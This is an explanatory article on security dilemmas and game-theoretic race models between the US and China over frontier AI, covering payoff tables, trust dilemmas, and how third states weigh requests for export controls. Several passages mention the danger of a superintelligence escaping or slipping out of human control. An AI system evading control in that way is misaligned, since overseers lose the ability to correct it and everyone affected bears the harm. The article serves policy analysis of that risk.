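# Security dilemmas in great-power coordination over frontier AI development

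## What a security dilemma is and who is in this one

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe, leaving both worse off. International relations scholars developed the idea to explain how countries that preferred peace ended up arming against each other and sometimes fighting. Writers on AI policy now apply it to the United States and China. The two countries are far ahead of all others in frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and each fears what the other could do with it. Each also wants other countries to help hold its rival back, which draws in governments outside the contest.

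Much of the fear concerns future systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people on most cognitive work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them on nearly all of it. Definitions of AGI vary. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines it as human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses a stricter definition, requiring a system to be at least as good as the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. Both AGI and superintelligence would need a great deal of compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI.

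The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in a 1950 article, "Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma". He argued that groups with no authority above them cannot be sure their neighbours will leave them alone, so they gather power. The neighbours then have more to fear and prepare for the worst, which gives the first group a reason to gather more power, even if none of them is aggressive.

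Jervis (1978) argues in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that many of the ways a state makes itself safer make other states less safe. States seldom have a defence as harmless to others as bars on a window. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and a navy that large could also cut off a rival's trade. When Germany built a fleet, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct. He agrees that the German fleet was an anti-British instrument, but notes that the British overlooked how German colonies and merchant ships were already at the mercy of the Royal Navy.

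In Jervis's account, the main driver of the dilemma is how much a state would suffer if it held back and the other side did not. He illustrates this with the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead. Its advocates answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." The argument over AGI depends on the same estimate of whether the state that comes second can recover, which formal models of racing take as an input.

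### Attack, defence and telling them apart

Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on two variables. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. Attack has the advantage when destroying the other side's army and taking its land is easier than defending one's own. The advantage can come from spending or timing. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of attack, a state can answer its rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival's next response is smaller again, and the arms race slows. If striking first gives an advantage, any crisis is dangerous because waiting is itself a risk.

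Beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can do as much harm as the actual balance between them. Bismarck's quick victories persuaded European statesmen that attack was stronger, so they lined up allies in advance and expected to lose little in the next war. When the crisis came in 1914, they felt strong pressure to move first. Trench warfare then showed that defence was stronger. No one can defend against nuclear weapons, but Jervis treats their effect as equivalent to defence having the advantage, because the victim of an attack can still destroy the attacker. Each superpower could protect its retaliatory force for much less than the other would have to spend to threaten it.

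Rendall and his co-authors collect warnings that advanced AI could help attackers, for instance by inventing biological weapons, finding an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or running an impenetrable missile shield. A rival would see even the shield as a threat, because a state that has one no longer needs to fear retaliation. The political scientist James Fearon argues, however, that countermeasures could thwart such schemes and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them. Others expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

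Nobody has settled this question, and it may be impossible to settle in advance. AI capability is harder to measure than planes and missiles, which are easy to count, and Rendall and colleagues describe the existing ways of assessing it as imprecise and often inaccurate. Two governments could look at the same systems and each conclude that it would win a war, or that it is about to fall behind. If 1914 is any guide, a belief in the power of attack would be dangerous even if it were false.

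The second variable is whether observers can tell the means of attack from the means of defence. Where they can, the dilemma nearly disappears. A state that only wants to be left alone can build forts, which its neighbours will recognise as defensive, and a state that starts buying offensive weapons gives warning of its plans. Governments can also agree to give up means of attack. In the naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands, so each became less able to attack the other. Plenty of diplomats thought the distinction between attack and defence hopeless. The Spanish negotiator Salvador de Madariaga joked that it depended on which end of the weapon you were looking at. Jervis thought this went too far, since a fort cannot cross a border, but he conceded that in many cases no judgment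 is possible.

Frontier AI has few purely defensive capabilities. A model that is good at finding flaws in software lets its owner repair its own networks or break into someone else's, and the owner can put off choosing until it uses the model. The same model can write code for a bank, help a chemist and sort intercepted messages for a spy agency. Compute is just as general-purpose. Jervis remarks that a new transport link alarms the neighbours most when it has no commercial value, because then only an army could want it. Data centres have obvious commercial value, so a new one in either country is weak evidence of hostile plans, but it is equally weak evidence of peaceful ones and would not reassure a worried government. The two sides also can't agree to give up only the offensive part of the technology, because it has no separate offensive part.

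Research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend, may be a partial exception, because it makes a country's AI less likely to escape its control and doesn't obviously threaten anyone. Rendall and his co-authors compare it to the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The United States shared information about these locks with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The comparison holds up to a point, but making a model more controllable also makes it more usable.

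Jervis's two variables give four possible worlds, and the worst is the one where attack has the advantage and looks the same as defence. With frontier AI, attack and defence clearly do look the same, but whether attack has the advantage is an open question. If defence has the advantage, each build-up will still alarm the other side, but both countries could be reasonably safe at once.

### Fear or ambition

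The security dilemma assumes states that would settle for security. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (Glaser 1997) describes it as the rational basis of what Jervis called the spiral model, in which states that seek only security still fuel competition and damage their relations. But reassurance gives a state that wants dominance no reason to stop, and concessions may help it succeed.

Jervis knew the danger of confusing an expansionist state with one that has limited aims. Partly because of their views on how the First World War began, British leaders in the 1930s believed Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, and they followed a policy that might have been suitable if they had been right. Gavin recalls in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis* that he was surprised to find Jervis arguing, in a later article, that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War. Anyone who applies the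 idea to the United States and China has to show that it fits.

The natural test of whether a state is seeking security rather than dominance is whether it would stop if it were certain that its rival had stopped. Its conduct alone seldom shows this. Jervis writes that states content with what they have must behave like aggressors when expansion is the only route to safety. Some governments also define security as being ahead, so two rivals that do so cannot both be secure. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, after meeting Xi Jinping in September 2026, President Trump said that the United States led China by at least a year, that it would not be "putting on brakes", and that a country in the lead does not open up its work to the other side. A president could say this because he wanted dominance or because he believed that second place was unsafe.

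China's aims are more disputed. Rendall and his co-authors argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China is not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it meant to get there first. They say the talk of a race comes mostly from the American side. A congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project in 2024, and technology companies with an interest in light regulation have lobbied along the same lines. Even American policy is inconsistent, since Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip sales to China. Rendall and his co-authors worry that talk of a race could lead to one. If China came to believe that the United States was racing, it might feel compelled to race too, and both would then risk losing the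 race, stumbling into war, or losing control of the technology. The third danger has no close parallel in older arms races. It also gives each side a stake in the other's competence, because no state gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence.

Chatham House, the London policy institute, takes the opposite view, that the United States and China are already in a race for supremacy whose main goal is AGI or superintelligence. In its account, the winner would gain an advantage no rival could match, and the loser would be in mortal danger. It also argues that neither country will accept binding limits. The United States hosts most of the leading companies and can regulate them at home, so it sees nothing to gain from a treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system. To indicate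 the scale of the race, Chatham House cites a forecast that Chinese AI investment would grow by 48 per cent in 2025, to $98 billion.

The spending figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the totals barely distinguish money for AI in factories and hospitals from money for superintelligence. Jervis's second variable also applies here. But the case that China is not racing relies on public statements and visible conduct, and a government that was racing might well hide it. CNAS's position between the two seems the safest. It finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not the guiding aim that it is in Silicon Valley, and may never become one. It adds that AGI would not bring geopolitical dominance by itself, because a state would still have to find worthwhile uses for it. If that is right, coming second is less catastrophic than the racing argument supposes.

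The same CNAS study inadvertently illustrates the dilemma. It advises Washington to rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Washington would see these steps as precautions, but an official in Beijing who read about them would have some reason to want China to develop AGI faster.

### Requesting, asked and target states

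Neither country can fully hold the other back on its own, because the supply chain for advanced chips and the data centres that use them are spread across several countries. This creates three roles: the requesting state, which wants help restraining an AI project; the target state, whose project it is; and the asked state, a third state that receives the request.

A recent case shows all three roles. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. The United States is the requesting state, China is the target, and a country that hosts such a data centre is the asked state. The rule is more an order than a request, but it works better if the host helps to enforce it. Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after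 Nvidia whiplash* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that rented overseas data centres would have supplied nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027.

### The talks as of December 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI more than they were a year ago, but have bound themselves to very little. Trump and Xi discussed it in Beijing in May. In Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The White House calls this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using the administration's preferred name for all AI, while the Chinese text uses "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said in November that the aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between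 our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rules, which two Chinese ministries opposed, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). In the Chinese account, Xi called for AI to always remain under human control. Trump announced the next day that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of what they would be or when negotiations would start. Bessent also spoke of an agreement that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree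 on human control of military SI* found no written statement from the talks that included it. A working incident channel could keep one side from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but nothing agreed so far limits what either country may build. Beijing has held off retaliating over the chip rules, and the two presidents expect to meet again in Florida in December.

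## When two rivals race and when both can hold back

Whether the United States and China could keep to a limit on frontier AI depends on what each government would gain by breaking it and what it would lose if the other broke it first. Game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, offers a way to work this out. The modeller gives each player a number, called a payoff, for every combination of choices, then looks for combinations in which neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. Such a combination, called a Nash equilibrium, is stable but may still be bad for everyone.

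*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applies the method to AI. It models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, each able to trade safety for speed. The team with the highest value of skill minus precautions wins, and the fewer precautions it took, the more likely a disaster is. The greater the enmity between teams, the worse it is for a team to lose. If two teams have maximum enmity and don't know anyone's abilities, including their own, and skill and corner-cutting count equally, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. It rises to 80 per cent with five teams, and falls to zero with two teams at half the enmity. If the two hostile teams learn how capable they are, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a team that knows it is weak, or knows its rival is close behind, has more reason to gamble.

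In that model, a disaster is never worse than losing to the most hated rival. Later models drop this assumption, and much of the case for restraint in them depends on that change.

### The RAND model

The simplest of the later models comes from *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the American research organisation RAND. Two countries simultaneously choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives a payoff A. The other can still adopt the technology, so it receives a smaller payoff B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the other comes first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents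 dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

Suppose first that the rival holds back. A country that also holds back can expect 0.5A + 0.5B. If it accelerates, it can expect (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting one from the other shows that accelerating pays when

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is the extra chance of coming first multiplied by how much better first place is than second, and the right side is the shared danger.

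Now suppose the rival accelerates. Accelerating as well yields 0.5A + 0.5B − c, while holding back yields xA + (1 − x)B − c. Accelerating is always the better reply, and the size of the danger doesn't change this because the cost c is the same in both cases.

When the inequality holds, each country does best by accelerating, whatever the other does. Both accelerate, and each ends up worse off by c than if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, named after two suspects who each gain by betraying the other, although both would do better if both kept silent. When c is larger than the left side of the inequality, holding back becomes the best reply to a rival that holds back, but accelerating is still the best reply to a rival that accelerates. This is a coordination game with two stable outcomes, one where both hold back and one where both accelerate, and the countries can get stuck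 in the second even though both would prefer the first.

In an example with invented numbers, first place is worth 100, second place is worth 20, and the cautious country has a 0.3 chance of winning. The left side is then 0.2 × 80, or 16.

| Choices | Payoffs if c = 10 | Payoffs if c = 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 66 for the one that accelerates, 34 for the other | 51 for the one that accelerates, 19 for the other |
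| Both accelerate | 50 each | 35 each |

When c is 10, a country whose rival is holding back can raise its payoff from 60 to 66 by accelerating, so a promise of restraint is worth little. When c is 25, the same move would cut its payoff from 60 to 51. But if it expects its rival to accelerate, it still does better by accelerating too (35) than by holding back (19). It should therefore hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above 64 per cent (16 divided by 25). If c were 17, just above the threshold, it would need to be 94 per cent sure. Above the threshold, then, both countries can hold back, but each may still need to be quite confident that the other will.

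Mutual racing is stable at any level of danger because the model assumes that both countries suffer the loss c whenever either accelerates, even if the cautious one gets to AGI first. A country that holds back alone therefore makes itself no safer. If the loss occurred only when the accelerating country won, mutual racing in the example would stop being stable once c passed about 53.

### A prize that comes only once

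Governments can revise their choice every year, and repetition often helps cooperation. If two players meet repeatedly with no known last round, each can threaten to stop cooperating for good if the other cheats, and a patient player will not give up future cooperation for one quick gain. AGI undermines this threat because its arrival ends the game. A country that accelerates and succeeds in the same round never faces the punishment.

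Abraham and colleagues model this with a probability p that AGI does not arrive in a given round. They then test a "grim trigger", under which both countries hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for ever. If we ignore what the countries earn along the way and keep c at 10, where a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, holding back is worth 60, while cheating once and then racing is worth 50 + 16(1 − p). The threat works if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round, because cheating is then worth 51.6, but it fails at 70 per cent, when cheating is worth 61.2. It stops working once the chance of arrival passes 62.5 per cent.

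The model keeps this chance fixed, but many people expect it to rise as the technology advances. The threat would then be weakest when AGI was close, which is when each side would most want to rely on it. If both governments expected to race at the end, they might also see little point in holding back earlier.

Income from ordinary AI progress matters too, since countries earn it even if AGI never comes. Suppose c is 25, each country commits to one pace throughout, and AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each round. Mutual restraint then fails if accelerating alone earns more than 1 extra per round. That is small next to a prize of 100, but it adds up over a long wait. Caution could earn more than racing if racing drew money away from useful products, but it would probably earn less if the fastest developer also sold the best ones.

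### How much trust restraint requires

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, had already argued that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They start from two beliefs common among people who favour racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments put survival first. If both are true, they argue, racing itself threatens survival. A nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose might attack before the project was complete. A jump in capability big enough to overpower such a rival would leave little time to learn how to control the system. The few people in charge of it would also have overwhelming power at home, which could end the democracy the race was meant to protect. Both countries should therefore prefer mutual restraint, and race only if they expect the other to. This trust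 dilemma has the same structure as RAND's coordination game.

One of their examples shows how a government could accept all this and still race. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if Washington holds back. If it considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, it will go ahead unless something brings the 20 per cent below 10.

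Katzke and Futerman argue that trust need not be complete, because mutual restraint is so much better than a mutual race. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. If racing alone brings 2 and holding back alone brings 0, a state should hold back whenever it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above about 11 per cent. If holding back alone brings −10 instead, the necessary chance rises to 58 per cent. Jervis thought that the fear of being the only one to hold back chiefly drove the security dilemma, and a state that puts survival first would feel that fear strongly. The argument that imperfect trust is enough therefore looks weaker than Katzke and Futerman suggest.

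Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, concentrate on what a state gets by racing alone. In their standard prisoner's dilemma, the payoff is 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower the payoff of a mutual race to 1, because racing is dangerous, and the payoff of racing alone to 3, because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else. Racing is then no longer always the better choice. They ask readers to take only the ranking of the payoffs seriously, but that ranking has racing alone tied with mutual restraint. If racing alone were even slightly better, the dilemma would return.

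Root (2026) is more pessimistic in a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperation produces the most economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Repeated play can support restraint in the model of Abraham and colleagues, so its effect seems to depend on what the players can do to each other between rounds. Root finds room for cooperation only after adding dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and loss of control.

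Tan (2025) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a very large shared danger would not stop a race already under way. In Tan's model, a state can deploy AGI now or let its rival do so. Suppose a safe AGI is worth 30 to whoever deploys it and nothing to the other side, deployment costs 10, and there is an even chance of a disaster in which each side loses 200. The state that deploys can expect 15 − 100 − 10 = −95, while the one that waits can expect −100. Deploying is better by 5, and a disaster ten times worse would not change that difference, because both sides would suffer it equally. Tan calls the range of cases in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", which grows as the disaster gets worse.

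The algebra is right, but it conflicts less with RAND's result than it appears to, because the same cancellation occurs in RAND's model when the rival accelerates. Tan takes the rival's acceleration as given, whereas Abraham and colleagues ask whether both states might hold back, a difference Tan acknowledges. If neither state deployed, both would be far better off than at −95. The result is therefore a good reason to reach an agreement early, but it gives little reason to think agreement is impossible.

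### A leader and a laggard

So far the two countries have been equals, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) gives one of them a lead. Each state either races or pauses, and its best choice depends on four quantities. The capability gap is the leader's advantage in areas such as computing power and research. The winner's advantage runs from 0, where losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, where the winner takes everything. The harm from losing control is measured relative to the value of winning safely, and can exceed it. Technological uncertainty in practice measures how much luck affects who wins. Roussel and colleagues describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one side always builds it.

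There is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if the winner raced and none if it paused. A state that pauses can still win, so "pause" here means developing with every precaution rather than observing the lasting ban that the word "moratorium" suggests.

Roussel and colleagues find four possible outcomes: both states pause, both race, only the laggard races, or the states face a trust problem in which mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable, as in RAND's coordination game. The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race in which luck plays a small part (an uncertainty of 0.1). In the right-hand column, the gap between the states is 0.2, which gives the leader an 88 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice. The figures are the harm from losing control, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1.

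| Outcome | Evenly matched states | A clear leader |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | below 1.6 | below 1.4 |
| Trust problem | 1.6 to 8.9 | does not arise |
| Only the laggard races | does not arise | 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | above 8.9 | above 3.6 |

When one state is clearly ahead, the laggard can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent by racing while the leader pauses. The leader may accept this, because it is still more likely than not to win, and a win after pausing is safe. This outcome does not occur in RAND's model, where caution by one side alone achieves nothing. Evenly matched states can sustain a mutual pause once the harm from lost control exceeds 1.6, or 0.8 if the winner's advantage drops from 1 to 0.7. A larger role for luck also lowers this threshold, because cutting corners then does less to decide who wins.

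The 15 per cent figure has the weakest support of any number in the model. Roussel and colleagues draw it from surveys of AI researchers, including one in which between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. No survey they cite measures how much safer a pause would be than a race. They also note that median forecasts of human extinction are nearer 5 per cent. If the formula used 5 per cent, evenly matched states could sustain a mutual pause only if the harm from lost control exceeded 2.9.

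Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two rival firms that can change speed at any time, and they think the results might apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances steadily, and disaster becomes possible only when the more capable firm gets ahead of it. When the danger is slight, only racing is stable. When the danger is severe, a leader does better to slow down for a while even if its rival never will, so unrestrained racing by both is not stable. Between these extremes, both racing and restraint are stable. In one example from this middle range, a leader facing a rival that never slows races because its payoff is 0.3448 if it keeps racing and 0.3396 if it slows until the rival catches up. The leader would do better to slow if the rival were willing to stop at the safe level. Secrecy makes restraint harder in this range, because a firm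 that can hide its progress has time to build a bigger lead before the other responds.

Tan and these two models differ on whether one state makes a disaster less likely by slowing down alone. A leader probably does, since its own systems are the most dangerous in existence, but a laggard that slows down does little about the leader's systems. The leader is therefore best placed to make restraint work. Trump says the United States is in the lead, but he has ruled out slowing down.

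### Unitary states, shared beliefs and a single winner

Nearly all these models treat a country as one player with one set of aims. Roussel and colleagues concede that an American government must also win an election every four years, which can favour choices that are bad for the country in the long run. Companies have their own views too. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for slowing frontier development so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of several rival firms backed him. A model with a single American player can represent only one of these positions.

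Abraham and colleagues also assume that both governments agree on the size of the prize and the danger. If, in the example, one government believes that c is 10 and the other believes it is 25, the first will accelerate whatever the other does. The second, if it knows this, will accelerate too, although it would have preferred mutual restraint, so the government less worried about AI decides the outcome for both. Roussel and colleagues argue that worry is growing, and cite open letters from researchers, polls of Americans, and the national AI safety institutes that several governments have set up since 2023, though little of this evidence shows how leaders in Beijing rate the danger.

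Fear of a disaster can also encourage racing. Tan shows that a state which trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has an extra reason to develop the technology first, and that this reason grows with the size of the feared disaster. If a disaster would do 200 units of harm and a government thinks its own system is 10 percentage points more likely to be safe, it will see a gain of 20 units from racing. Both governments can believe at the same time that their own system is safer. There is also some dispute about whether speed is dangerous at all. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers, Sarah Kreps argues that faster development of AGI could make relations between the powers more stable.

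The assumption of a single winner may be the weakest. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that dominating a rival might take a lead of many steps, not just one or two. A lead that large would be hard to keep, since a rival can steal a model's weights or train its own system on answers from the leader's model. In RAND's terms, this brings the value of second place closer to that of first. Raising B from 20 to 60 in the example lowers the threshold from 16 to 8, so a danger of 10 is enough to make mutual restraint stable. But a loser that can catch up may also keep building. If both states eventually built superintelligence, each with an independent 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, the combined risk would be almost 28 per cent.

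### What changes with a third state

Some models allow more than two players, but the extra players are also racers. Armstrong and colleagues found that more teams usually mean more danger. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of simplified AI races between up to five companies, the payoff in each round depends on how many rivals play safe, not on which ones. Which rival holds back matters a great deal to a state that Washington asks to help restrain China. That state is deciding whether to make the race harder for another country, not trying to win it.

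If third states could slow whichever country accelerated, raising a cautious country's chance of winning in the RAND example from 0.3 to 0.45, the danger needed to make mutual restraint stable would fall from 16 to 4, so a danger of 10 would be enough. Slowing only China would instead widen the American lead. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a clear leader is readier to pause than a state with an evenly matched rival, but the cost at which the laggard would join a pause rises from 1.6 to 3.6. Slowing only China could therefore give the United States more room for caution while giving China more reason to race.

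None of the models includes separate payoffs for the asked state. That state would share in any catastrophe but cannot win first place, and its payoff from second place may depend on which great power wins. The models also omit the trade it might lose with China and whether it could rely on the United States to slow down once China had.

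## What a third state weighs when asked to restrain someone else's project

When Washington or Beijing asks another government to help restrain its rival, that government's answer depends on how much it fears the rival's project, how much its help would achieve and what it would lose by helping.

### What a requesting state can ask for

The most direct request is to stop supplying something the target needs. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would press allies to tighten their limits on selling chipmaking machines to China, and on repairing and updating machines already there. Zhang (2026) reports in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* that Washington would have 150 days, or up to 240 with an extension, to agree on matching restrictions with its allies. If talks failed and further delay would harm American security, the Commerce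 Department would have to restrict certain foreign-made equipment itself.

Countries that make neither chips nor chipmaking machines can refuse to host data centres for the target's companies, or join wider sanctions on its trade. A requesting state may also want them to stay out of its rival's coalition. Reuters' *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* describes a draft State Department letter to 35 governments about Pax Silica, the American-led coalition on AI supply chains. The draft would bar members from also belonging to a conflicting body, evidently a reference to the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO), which Xi Jinping launched in July 2026. The least demanding request is that the third state use whatever goodwill it has with the target to argue for limits.

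China also recruits partners. The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* cites a report that Chinese officials offered South-East Asian governments "exclusive privileges" for backing their framework. The stated aims of WAICO, the China-led bloc, are to coordinate AI strategies, rules and standards and to help developing countries, so joining it is a much smaller concession than giving up exports.

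### The terms of the decision

A state asked to restrain someone else's project first weighs how much it fears that project, meaning how much worse off it would be if the project succeeded than if it failed. That depends on who would lead instead. A government that feared American and Chinese superintelligence equally would gain little from stopping only one of them. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, argues that most middle powers underestimate how fast AI is advancing, which would make them fear such a project too little. Leicht wrote after the Trump administration scrapped its predecessor's chip export rules in 2025, and the gap has probably narrowed since, as AI systems have become able to hack on their own. A government may also have a more urgent enemy. Freedom Bunker's *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) quotes an analysis by the Center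 for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, that identifies Russia, not China, as Europe's main security problem.

A third state's fear of a project is a reason to help restrain it only to the extent that its help would reduce the danger. Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, cites a result from trade theory that where goods are interchangeable, a country can affect the target's terms of trade only if it controls more than half of production. Below that share, the target buys elsewhere. A state that is the only possible maker of a good has far more influence, but this may not last. Roger Dassen, finance chief of ASML, the Dutch maker of the most advanced chipmaking machines, argues that tighter restrictions would speed up China's work on its own machines. Dassen has a commercial reason to say so, but the effect is plausible, and it would reduce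 the benefit of withholding machines over time.

A third state that restrains someone else's project stands to lose trade. Zhang reports that ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025. The target may also retaliate, as China did when it used its near-monopolies over critical minerals against American tariffs. A state that gives up one great power's market also becomes more dependent on the other, which can then ask more of it. Dependence aversion would add to this concern, but even a government without it might worry about its future bargaining position.

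The requesting state can counter these costs by promising a payment for agreeing or threatening a penalty for refusing. Either affects the third state's decision only to the extent that the third state believes it will be carried out.

As an illustration, a state should comply when

m × F + q × P > T + R + D

F is the harm the third state expects from the project, and m is how much the state's help lowers the chance of that harm. P is the payment plus any penalty it avoids by agreeing, and q is the chance that the requesting state follows through. The downsides of agreeing are lost trade (T), expected retaliation (R) and added reliance on the requesting state (D).

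The table uses invented numbers for two states that fear the project equally.

| | Supplier of a key input | State without one |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared (F) | 100 | 100 |
| Fall in its probability (m) | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Benefit of helping (m × F) | 20 | 1 |
| Lost trade (T) | 14 | 1 |
| Retaliation (R) | 6 | 2 |
| Added reliance (D) | 5 | 2 |
| Total cost | 25 | 5 |
| Payment needed if q = 0.5 | more than 10 | more than 8 |

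Neither state helps without a payment. If their fear doubled, the supplier would help without one because its benefit would rise to 40, but the other state would still refuse. Persuading governments that the danger is real should therefore work much better on key suppliers than on everyone else. Paying suppliers is also better value, since a payment of about 10 to the supplier removes 20 percentage points of risk, while a payment of about 8 to the other state removes one point and so costs 16 times as much per point.

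The terms in the formula are not fully independent. A payment in American chips adds to the recipient's reliance on the United States. A threat to impose the same restriction anyway, as the MATCH Act would, can also backfire. A supplier that refused and was then overruled would lose the same trade and see the same fall in risk as one that agreed, but China would have less reason to punish it. In the example, it would come out 6 ahead if neither retaliation nor added reliance followed, compared with 5 behind if it agreed without payment. The Dutch government is trying to stop the bill from passing, which suggests that it expects less benefit from the restriction than the example assumes, or that it places a high value on control of its own export policy.

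### Free-riding

Each government counts only the harm to itself. Suppose ten states, including the key supplier, fear the project equally, and the supplier's help in restraining it would be worth 20 to each of them. The help would be worth 200 to the group and cost the supplier 25, but the supplier would refuse because its own benefit is only 20. Each of the other nine would like the supplier to act but would like someone else to pay for it, which is known as free-riding.

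Drezner compares keeping a sanctions coalition together to a prisoner's dilemma. All the members may prefer joint sanctions to none, but each does better if it trades while the others keep their sanctions in place. The temptation to defect grows with the coalition, because a defector can gain more business and any single member's contribution matters less. The danger of losing control over a superintelligence is so widely shared that every country has a reason to want restraint but also an excuse to leave it to others.

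### Abandonment and entrapment

Many of the states that Washington asks for help also depend on it for protection. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, argues that allies face a security dilemma among themselves. A state that withholds support risks abandonment, where its ally leaves or fails to help when needed. Giving support may embolden the ally, and it risks entrapment, where the state is drawn into a conflict in which it has little or no interest. In the inequality, fear of abandonment raises the penalty for refusing, while fear of entrapment adds to the harm from retaliation and reliance.

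Scholars usually expect weaker allies to worry more about abandonment and stronger ones about entrapment. *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) argues that a weaker ally can fear both intensely, because it cannot prevent or escape either outcome. In the late 1950s, Japan worried that the American bases on its soil would draw it into conflict with the Soviet Union or China, and the treaty gave it no way to influence American conduct.

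It is less clear how often states are drawn into an ally's conflict. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have found no case in which an emboldened ally trapped the United States in a war. That is modest comfort to a weaker state, which has fewer ways to stay out and can lose a market in a chip dispute even without a war.

Snyder thought the alliance dilemma was milder when two superpowers dominated the world. Their allies had no other patron to turn to, but the superpowers had strong reasons to defend them, so the allies could quarrel openly with their patron. Frontier AI also has two leading powers, which might help explain why the Dutch feel able to refuse. But the United States needs Dutch machines as it seldom needed any one small ally's army. This mutual dependence is more like that among European allies in 1914, when Snyder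 found the dilemma at its worst.

### Costly leadership and fragile coalitions

The political scientist Lisa Martin has studied how a leading state gets others to join its sanctions. Her book *Coercive Cooperation* (1992) shows that sanctions coalitions are often formed through coercion. *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions* (Martin 1993) argues that other states have an incentive to free-ride on the leader, which tries to overcome this by linking sanctions to another issue through threats or side payments. Whether this works depends on whether the other states believe the leader.

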